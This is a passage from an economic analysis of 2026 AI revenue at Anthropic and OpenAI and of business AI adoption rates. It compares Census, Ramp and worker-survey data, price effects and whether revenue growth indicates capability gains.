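Most of the year's growth probably came from existing customers spending more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. If that figure covers the same periods as the quarterly revenue, those customers brought in roughly three-quarters of the total.

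Growth can also change within a quarter without showing in the quarterly total. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated monthly revenue by combining press reports of the quarterly totals with the July run rate. July's run rate of $65 billion implies about $5.4 billion of revenue that month. That leaves about $11.5 billion for August and September, so revenue would have grown only about 4% a month after July, or 1.65-fold a year.

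This rough estimate depends heavily on the July figure. If July revenue was $5 billion, only 8% lower, the same quarterly total implies growth of about 12% a month, or fourfold a year. Blodget also noted that Anthropic reportedly gave investors no run rate for September, which he took as a sign that the figure would not have impressed them. That is weak evidence, since a company about to publish a full quarter's accounts has less need to quote a run rate.

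OpenAI's slowdown came later and was sharper. Its recognized revenue rose nearly 50%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, about as fast as Anthropic's. But its run rate at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. That shortfall implies a planned run rate of about $62 billion. In October OpenAI had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now require 40% growth in one month.

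OpenAI's growth has been uneven before. The 70% rise between June and September would mean more than eightfold growth if it continued for a year. Neither that rate nor the later two-month standstill is a good guide to the company's long-term growth.

### What might have caused it

Journalists, investors and the companies themselves have suggested several causes, and more than one of them is probably at work.

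Prices for leading US models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and mid-August 2026, according to an index by the data company Silicon Data, reported in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. If every customer paid a quarter less, usage would have to rise by a third to keep revenue level.

The effect on Anthropic in the third quarter was much smaller. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Adding that back would raise quarterly growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%. Lower prices encourage more use, so the true loss may have been smaller.

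Price cuts could explain more of what happened in the fourth quarter, because the large cuts both companies made on 22 September came too late to affect third-quarter revenue much. OpenAI's usage could have risen considerably in October and November even though its revenue did not.

**A shortage of computing power.** Blodget suggested that Anthropic may have been unable to serve everyone who wanted to buy. The company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. It probably paid that premium because it needed the capacity urgently. But a company that is turning customers away has little reason to cut prices by 40%, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5, unless the new model needs much less computing power for the same work.

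**Rivals.** Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reported in August that cost-conscious customers were increasingly turning to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI also seems to have won some of Anthropic's customers. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, "ended up with a very high bill" and began looking for an alternative.

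Anthropic warns in its prospectus that most of its large customers have no long-term contracts and can cut their spending at any time. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could explain why one of them grew more slowly, but not why their combined growth slowed.

**The reception of GPT-6.2.** The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed OpenAI's stagnation on its newest model, which several early testers disliked. The timing fits only the second half of the period, because GPT-6.2 came out in November and revenue had apparently stopped growing in October. With GPT-6.1 cancelled, OpenAI had no new flagship model to sell in October. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Forlini names as a growing competitor, came out in late November, so it can't explain October's stagnation either.

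In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) relays a more direct explanation from insiders, who say that customers have not increased their spending. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's advertising business was growing quickly and that OpenAI was still in the "very early stages" of realizing AI's economic potential.

**The end of a surge in coding.** In August, before the third-quarter figures came out, You and Bye suggested that the year's growth might be a temporary burst. In their account, coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and spending jumped as programmers adopted them. Once most interested customers had adopted them, growth would slow until AI became useful for another large kind of work.

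ChatGPT had similarly taken OpenAI from $28 million in revenue in 2022 to a $1 billion run rate in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024.

This explanation fits the timing at both companies better than the others do. Anthropic led in coding agents and grew fastest in the first half of 2026. OpenAI was still catching up, and its best quarter came later. Friar and Taylor credited the summer's growth to GPT-5.6, the coding tool Codex and a workplace agent called ChatGPT Work.

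OpenAI's run rate grew 70% in one quarter, then not at all in the next two months. A fading surge doesn't explain this sudden stop, because it would normally slow growth gradually, as it did at Anthropic. OpenAI halved some of its prices just before growth stopped, which is a plausible reason, but the company has not published the usage figures that would test it.

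## How quickly are businesses adopting AI?

In late 2025, four sources gave very different figures for AI use at work in the United States. The Census Bureau put adoption at 18% of firms. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, found that 45% of businesses paid for AI. In a survey of workers, 41% said they used generative AI on the job, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

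All four figures can be roughly right because each measures something different. By November 2026, the Census figure had reached 25%. Adoption sped up during 2026, but only to about its 2025 growth rate.

### Why the estimates range from 18% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the three surveys. The Ramp figure comes from Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

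| Source | Who provides the answer | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | A representative of each firm | Use of AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Ramp AI Index | Nobody; Ramp looks at its customers' payments | A payment for an AI product during the month | 45% of businesses in the sample |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for the person's job | 41% of workers |
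| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Use of AI by the firm | 78% of the labour force |

The 18% and 78% figures differ partly because the first counts every firm equally and the second weights each firm by its number of employees. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 10% by firm and 55% by employment. In the actual economy, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, and large firms use AI the most.

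However, weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 Census responses from November 2025 to early 2026. The same responses gave an adoption rate of 18% when weighted by firm and 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap, which suggests that it matters less than Allen thought likely.

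Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who answers and how they interpret the question. About a tenth of the Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives should know more, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The figure from the executives' survey also fell from 78% to 54% when the question covered only large language models.

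The 41% of workers who report using AI is hard to reconcile with the Census data. Bonney and colleagues also asked firms whether their workers used AI for their tasks, and firms employing 41% of the workforce said yes. The match is a coincidence, because a firm can say yes if only a few of its employees use AI, so the share of workers who use it should be well below 41%. Either many people use AI without the knowledge of whoever answers the Census survey for their firm, or those respondents ignore minor uses. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major factor, because executives report such high rates of AI use.

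### The Census question changed twice

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Allen calculates that adoption grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

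The wording excluded many uses of AI, so a law firm that used it to write advertisements, or a factory that used it to screen job applicants, could truthfully answer no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's finding that some people who answered no then said in interviews that they used AI for hiring, accounting or research.

European data give an idea of how many AI-using firms a survey question misses when it covers only production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 21% of AI-using firms in the European Union use AI in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. So the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production.

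On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, though almost none of the increase was real growth. Multiplying the old figures by a single number can't make them comparable with the new ones, because the new wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A Census economist who opposed the change told Ramp that it meant starting again.

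Combining results from surveys with different questions can make growth look like decline. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found that just under 6% of firms had used at least one of five AI-related technologies, including automated guided vehicles, in 2018. Comparing this with the 3.7% for September 2023 would suggest that a smaller share of businesses used AI after ChatGPT came out than in 2018.

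The rate under the broader question stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose more quickly, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to Bureau figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The Bureau changed the wording again in the next round because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the change would affect the answers. So far it has made little visible difference. The rate was 24.2% in the first round with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, which covers the two weeks to 1 November. The new question also gives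 more specific examples, such as marketing and coding, so it may have slightly raised or lowered the rate.

Large firms remain well ahead. Willison averaged the six surveys up to 4 October by number of employees:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

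The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to 19 employees. Allen cites research finding that young firms, which are often tiny, are active users. A large firm can report using AI even if only one department does, so large firms' higher adoption rate doesn't show that AI has changed more of their work.

Adoption also varies by industry. In spring 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 14% of retailers. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

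### What payments show

Ramp's index records what businesses buy, so it doesn't depend on how survey questions are worded. Ramp says the index now covers more than 85,000 American businesses. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service.

Ramp's index is based on payments, so it misses free tools and AI features built into other software, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp thinks the index undercounts Google in particular, because many businesses get Gemini free with their office software.

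The sample is a bigger problem for estimating national adoption. Ramp is a young financial technology company, so its customers probably lean towards technology firms. In October 2025, 74% of the technology businesses in the index paid for AI, compared with 36% of the retailers, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). At those rates, a sample split equally between the two would show 55% adoption, while a sample with nine retailers for every technology firm would show 40%. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the index to report that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure applies only to Ramp's sample.

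The index is more useful for following changes, though short-term movements can be misleading. In November 2025 it was flat at 45%, with slight declines in finance and technology. Later that month, Apollo's *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025) presented charts of Ramp and Census data as signs of a slowdown. In December the index rose 1.6 points to 46.6%, its largest monthly gain since April. By October 2026 it had reached 56.8% (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*), an average gain of about one point a month after the flat spell.

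Ramp had also reported a small fall in adoption for June 2025, which did not last. The next month, it revised its model to capture some kinds of AI spending better (Ramp, 2025). When companies start charging for AI in new ways, an index based on payments can miss customers until it is updated.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Ramp also tracks which companies its customers pay:

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
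|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| May 2026 | 39% | 41% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Anthropic took the lead among business customers in May 2026, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) ("OpenAI closes in on Anthropic among business customers"). In August, both Begeek and Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was catching up. But by October, Anthropic's lead was twice as large as in May.

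Most of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying another AI company. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 28 percentage points between December and October, while the share paying any AI company rose by 10. Even if every business new to paying for AI had chosen Anthropic, the other 18 points would have had to come from businesses that were already paying for it.

Those buyers mostly added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI, whose share also rose. In October the two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses, about half of those that bought AI, must therefore have paid both. The same calculation for December 2025 gives a minimum of 7%. Businesses that buy from two suppliers can easily move work from one to the other, so these shares are a poor measure of how much each company sells.

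xAI remains far smaller but is growing fast. Its share reached 6.3% in October, up 2.2 points in a month.

### A few firms account for most of the spending

An adoption rate measures the share of firms or workers that use AI, but not how much each one uses it. A restaurant with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a software company that runs coding agents all day.

AI spending is unequal across businesses, according to Kharazian's October figures. The median business spent $16.32 per employee that month, less than the $20 price of a standard chatbot subscription. Businesses in the top 10% spent $801 per employee, and those in the top 1% spent $10,200. In July, the top 1% had spent $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times what the typical company spent, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026).

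The top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Many of these heavy spenders are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. If a few hundred of them cut back, sales could therefore fall even as thousands of ordinary firms sign up.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that more than 500 businesses were each spending at an annualized rate of over $1 million on its products, up from about a dozen two years earlier. By early April, the number had passed 1,000. This count can exaggerate growth in customers, because it rises by one when an existing customer's yearly bill goes from $900,000 to $1.1 million. But it shows that heavy use had spread beyond a handful of companies.

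Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of adopters. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimated that enterprise spending on AI had reached $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's market. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a large market. If spending grew fourfold while the number of firms using AI grew by 45%, as in the Census data, the average adopter spent about 2.8 times as much. This calculation is rough because the two sources cover different groups of firms, but it suggests that higher spending per firm contributed more to the growth than new adopters did.

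Growth in AI spending slowed in the autumn. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, and spending per employee fell in November among the top 1%, the top 10% and the median firm. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) attributes part of the November weakness to Thanksgiving. It also finds that spending growth slows as firms gain experience. A typical firm's AI spending grows by 23.6% a month in its first year but by only 6.8% a month by the eighteenth month.

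Firms' use of AI can keep growing even when their spending on it grows more slowly. Token prices fell by 21% in about a month while spending on tokens rose slightly at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so usage must have grown by more than a quarter. For Ramp's customers at least, this supports the view that price cuts, rather than weaker use, held back AI companies' revenue in October.

### What workers use AI for

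Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, the clearest sign in these data of a second large use.

The Census study covered a wider range of firms and found that most of those using AI used it narrowly. Among AI-using firms, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions surveyed. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Among firms whose workers used generative AI for their tasks, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and about half for searching for information. Two-thirds of users said AI only helped people do existing tasks, without replacing them or creating new ones. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

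Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found the same pattern among workers. Nearly 14,000 respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey reviewed the most important tasks in their occupations and reported which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

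Half of US employees used AI at work in February 2026, but only 13% used it every day, according to a Gallup poll described in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

The average worker who uses AI doesn't seem to be saving more time with it than a year ago. Generative AI saved 1.6% of all US work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Over the same period, the share of workers using it rose from 32.7% to 43.4%. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of workers using AI gives a saving of about 5% of each user's hours in both years, or two hours in a 40-hour week, so the growth in total time saved came from new users.

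Experienced users may be getting more out of AI even though the average time saved has not changed. The survey found that people with at least six months' experience used AI for more tasks than newer users did. If beginners also save less time than average, experienced users must have saved more in 2026 than in 2025 for the average to stay the same.

AI agents could change this by working without a person present, but Ramp's data show little sign of that so far. If agents worked around the clock, each day would account for about 14% of weekly token use. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, when it almost matched Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. An agent that someone starts on Tuesday morning may still work alone for hours, so the figures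 are stronger evidence against the automated "software factory" than against agents in general.

### Personal computers, the internet and the cloud

Whether AI is the fastest-spreading technology in history, as people often say, depends on the starting date and what counts as use. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, compare the share of people who used each technology, counting from its first mass-market product. They start with the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers, 1995 for the internet, and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI.

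In one comparison, overall adoption of generative AI was faster than that of personal computers or the internet. About 20% of US adults used a computer three years after the IBM PC came out, and about 20% used the internet after two years. Generative AI reached 45% in less than two years.

At work, AI's lead over the PC was smaller at first. About 25% of workers used a computer on the job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out. Bick and colleagues originally judged that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. AI was ahead in later surveys, with 41% of workers using it on the job after three years and 45% after three and a half. Computer use did not reach that level until about 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC. The gap may be wider, because the early computer figures include people who used computers other than PCs.

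These comparisons cover comparable groups of people but don't account for how much easier AI was to start using. In 1984 an employer had to buy an expensive computer before anyone could use it, while a worker in 2023 could open a free website on a computer already on the desk. Occasional use spreads quickly when a technology is easy to try, so a comparison based on daily use would probably favour AI less.

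The best comparison between AI and cloud adoption comes from the European Union's yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees, which covers both technologies. The share of firms buying cloud services was about 19% in 2014, eight years after Amazon launched its first major ones, and 36% in 2020. The share using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, or about six points a year, which is about twice the rate for cloud services. The comparison is imperfect because the cloud figures include only paid services, while the AI figures include free tools. The AI question also covers older methods such as image recognition, so adoption by this measure began long before ChatGPT.

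### Evidence from other countries

American workers use AI more than European workers, yet surveys of firms long seemed to show that European firms were ahead. The St. Louis Fed economists traced most of this discrepancy to the US Census question, which asked only about using AI in production. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, compared with about 4% in the European Union. If American firms had the same ratio of production use to other uses as European firms, about 34% of them would have used AI for some purpose, a rate that would rank among the highest in Europe.

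The new Census question yielded only half that figure. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind people of uses that a single general question would not. The two surveys still can't show whether US or European businesses are ahead.

Asking firms in several countries the same questions avoids this problem. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week using it. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

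The highest figures come from surveys of large organizations. In a mid-2026 McKinsey survey across 97 countries, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of the respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. A survey with this mix of respondents can't give the adoption rate for firms in general.

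### Has adoption accelerated?

Adoption began to rise faster around the start of 2025. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fitted two straight lines to the old Census series and found that the slope increased from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, though Poleg calls the result exploratory. EIG dates the change to early 2025, six months after firms' expectations of using AI started to rise.

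The newer Census question shows a second speed-up. The Bureau surveys a different sixth of its sample in each two-week round, so an average of six rounds covers the whole sample and removes much of the noise. These averages come from the figures that Kent Applied lists, and stop before the "Super Intelligence" wording:

| Six rounds ending | Average adoption | Gain | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
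| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points | 28% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points | 51% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 64% |

The growth rate of AI adoption rose twice in a row, so adoption accelerated. Adoption in the first half of 2025 matched what firms had predicted six months earlier, but it later exceeded their forecasts. In the spring of 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about 25% were using it that autumn.

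Very small firms played a large part in the rise in AI use. Because 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, the national figure can't rise quickly unless more of them adopt AI. Between December and May, AI use rose significantly only among firms with at least 20 employees, and less than 20% of firms with one to four employees used it. By October, the average for that smallest group was 23.3%.

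The speed-up looks smaller over a longer period. Growth of 64% a year is about the same as the 68% Allen found for the year to September 2025. The early months of 2026 were unusually slow, and the new series is too short to show whether adoption follows a seasonal pattern.

Adoption rates can't exceed 100%, so comparing sources at different levels of adoption requires a measure without that limit, such as the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. If adoption follows a standard S-curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year.

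| Measure | Period | Adoption rate | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question | September 2024 to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 1.8 times |
| Census, broader question | November 2025 to November 2026 | 17.3% to 25.0% | 1.6 times |
| Ramp | October 2025 to October 2026 | 44.8% to 56.8% | 1.6 times |
| Workers | August 2024 to August 2025 | 33.3% to 37.4% | 1.2 times |
| Workers | May 2025 to May 2026 | 35.1% to 45.2% | 1.5 times |

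The Census and Ramp rates are far apart, but over the past year as a whole both grew at the same speed, no faster than the old Census series did. Adoption among workers did accelerate between the two periods, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The largest quarterly gain, 3.4 points, came in late 2025, and the gain had shrunk to 1.8 points by the second quarter of 2026.

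Firms that still don't use AI may be harder to persuade. Most of them say it doesn't apply to their business, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. A lower price alone won't lead a firm to adopt AI if it sees no use for it, but some of these firms will change their minds, as many very small firms seem to have done in 2026.

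## Do revenue and adoption show how fast capabilities are improving?

Over periods of a year or less, revenue and adoption are poor guides to how fast AI capabilities are improving, because revenue can grow rapidly without better models and can stall even as models improve. Rapid growth that lasts for many years is better evidence of improvement, because the market for a technology that has stopped improving eventually fills up.

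People often treat short bursts of revenue growth as evidence too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive. It presents "AI revenue explodes" as its first piece of evidence, before METR's time horizon chart.

### The argument from revenue to capability

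The argument is that buyers pay for what is useful to them, and a model's usefulness depends on what it can do, so when revenue grows faster, capabilities must be improving faster. The argument is appealing partly because developers can tune a model to a benchmark more easily than they can persuade customers to keep paying for something useless. You and Bye describe revenue as a real-world indicator of usefulness, since people and businesses pay almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models.

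Buyers mostly pay for usefulness, but they often have to guess how useful AI will be. In the spring of 2026, technology companies went through a phase of "tokenmaxxing", treating heavy use of AI as a goal in itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal leaderboards of token use in May, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). By September, companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their employees, even though AI models had not become less useful.

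Prices also understate usefulness, because competition passes much of the benefit to customers. Tunguz (2026) estimates in *The AI Colander* that the price of a given level of performance falls roughly tenfold a year. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a firm, and AI did it for $10 last year and does it for $1 now. The firm's gain has risen from $90 to $99, but the developer's revenue from the task has fallen by 90%.

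A more capable model isn't always more useful, because many jobs don't need the best one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied usage on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. For many uses, the extra ability of frontier models didn't seem to justify their higher prices.

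Capable models can also be unpleasant to work with. GPT-6.2 was near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out, but it accounted for only 5.9% of spending on programmatic access to models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth", 虎嗅网, 2026) reports these figures. It also reports that Sam Altman called the new models very smart but admitted that OpenAI had much to do to make them easier to work with.

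Even if both premises were completely true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the premises relate how much people spend to how capable the models are, while the conclusion is about how fast each is growing. Spending takes time to catch up with a new capability, so it can keep growing long after the models stop improving.

### Customers, usage and price

An AI company's revenue is the product of three quantities:

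revenue = number of customers × usage per customer × price per unit of usage

None of them is a measure of capability. The table shows an imaginary company that sells access to its model by the token.

| | Customers | Tokens per customer each month | Price per million tokens | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 10 million | $10 | $100 million |
| Same model, wider use | 2.5 million | 20 million | $10 | $500 million |
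| Better model, lower price | 1.25 million | 20 million | $4 | $100 million |
| Better model, customers lost to rivals | 0.5 million | 20 million | $10 | $100 million |

In the second row, revenue rises fivefold although the model hasn't changed, because more firms have heard of it and existing customers have moved from trials to daily use. In the last two rows, the model has improved and each customer uses it twice as much, but revenue is the same as at the start.

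You and Bye expect diffusion to have effects this large in reality. If the industry's leaders pass $300 billion in yearly revenue and capabilities then freeze in August 2027, they think AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

Adoption rates measure only the number of customers, which matters least for revenue because a few firms do most of the spending. Adoption also may not rise when an important advance arrives. The share of businesses paying for AI stayed flat in November 2025, and Ramp concluded that the effect of the latest advances had faded. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month, and spending on coding agents then surged.

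Usage per customer is more closely tied to capability. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), business users of Claude who didn't use its coding agent, Claude Code, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The heaviest 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much. People have a reason to buy far more tokens for an agent that can work through a long programming task than for a chatbot.

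But usage also depends on whether the developer has enough chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out sooner at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding tool surged. When demand exceeds supply, a new data centre can raise revenue even if the models don't improve.

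Price changed the most in 2026. Roytburg reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. They would have had to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. The fall came partly from price cuts and partly from customers switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. In 2025, by contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant even as individual models became cheaper, because buyers kept moving to better ones.

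### Do lower prices pay for themselves?

Optimists reply that cheaper tokens lead people to use so many more that total spending rises. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant:

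change in spending = (change in price)^(1 − elasticity)

The changes in price and use are both expressed as multipliers, so halving the price is a change of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use and spending stays the same. Spending rises by 7% with an elasticity of 1.1 and falls by 29% with an elasticity of 0.5.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above 1 from day-to-day differences in what competing providers charged for the same model. Some of that response to price comes from customers switching providers, so they thought the elasticity for the whole market was probably too low for the Jevons paradox to apply in the short run.

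A price cut can raise adoption without any improvement in capabilities. OpenAI discounted two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of them rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. Use of the largest version, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. Most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other labs, which means that much of the increase was use that shifted from rivals. A rise in one company's sales after a price cut therefore doesn't show that people are doing that much more with AI.

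In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this the Jevons paradox in action. But coding agents had also become much better over the same months, which would have raised demand even if prices had not fallen.

Kedrosky (2026) reports in *Chart of the Day* that spending on OpenRouter had levelled off by November, even though prices had fallen 13-fold in a year. Kedrosky says the price elasticity of demand is approaching zero, which means that lower prices barely increase usage. That can't be the whole explanation, because spending would then have fallen almost as fast as prices unless something else was increasing demand. Because spending stayed level while prices fell, people must still be using many more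 tokens. OpenRouter also serves mostly developers, so its customers may behave differently from the rest of the market.

### Stacked S-curves or one market filling up

You and Bye offer two accounts of the growth in AI revenue. In one, each new capability threshold opens a market that AI could not serve before, and spending in that market follows its own S-curve. Chat was one such market in 2023, and coding agents became another in late 2025. Total revenue is the sum of these S-curves, so how long it keeps growing depends on how many thresholds remain. You and Bye suggest that the next ones could be agents that can take on large projects and the automation of office work outside programming.

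In the other account, frontier AI is a single market that is becoming saturated, as the markets for earlier technologies did. The models may keep improving, but the easy technical gains run out, the products mature and most people who want them already have them.

The standard formula for an S-curve shows how the two accounts differ:

growth rate = r × (1 − R/K)

R is current revenue, K is the most the market could ever spend, and r is the growth rate when the market is almost empty. If K is $100 billion, the growth rate falls to half of r when revenue reaches $50 billion and to a tenth of r at $90 billion. If a new capability then raises K to $1 trillion, the growth rate jumps from 10% of r to 91%. Revenue grows about nine times as fast, even though the step in capability may have been no larger than the ones before it.

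Even if revenue is a sum of S-curves, it's a poor measure of how fast models are improving. Models that improved at a steady rate would still produce bursts of revenue growth when they crossed a threshold and slower growth in between.

The accounts make very different predictions for the next two years. You and Bye describe a maturing market as one where growth slows from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and eventually to 20% or 30%. If new thresholds keep arriving often enough, revenue could continue to triple. Starting from the $105 billion run rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had together in August 2026, this gives:

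| | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| New thresholds sustain tripling | $315 billion | $945 billion |
| One market fills up | $210 billion | $315 billion |

The tripling would probably be uneven. Revenue could grow slowly for a year and then more than make up for it when the next market opened.

### The divergence of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, several points above the earlier trend, but Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed and OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat. In August, You and Bye had already noticed that growth might be slowing. The two companies' combined run rate almost doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again.

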